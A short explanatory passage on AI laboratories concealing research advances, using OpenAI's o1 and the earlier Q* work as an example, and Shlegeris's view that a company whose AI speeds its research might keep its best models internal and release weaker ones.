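Some methods are hard to hide once a company sells a product that uses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea outsiders can easily notice and reconstruct. Anyone could see that o1 worked through a problem before answering, even though OpenAI hid the details.

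OpenAI may have gained more by hiding the result itself. Shlegeris dates the underlying work, known as Q*, to November 2023 at the latest, ten months before OpenAI released o1-preview. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the approach. OpenAI was still developing the model during those ten months, and other laboratories were publishing related research by mid-2024, so not all of that time was a lead over rivals. But for most of it, competitors had no public demonstration to convince them that the approach deserved a large budget.

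Hiding a result is expensive, because a company cannot sell a model it keeps to itself. Shlegeris therefore expects competition to shorten such delays in the near future. He thinks this could reverse if one company's AI systems start to speed up its research so much that it is confident of staying ahead. That company could use its best models internally and release weaker ones, and its rivals would not know what they had to match.
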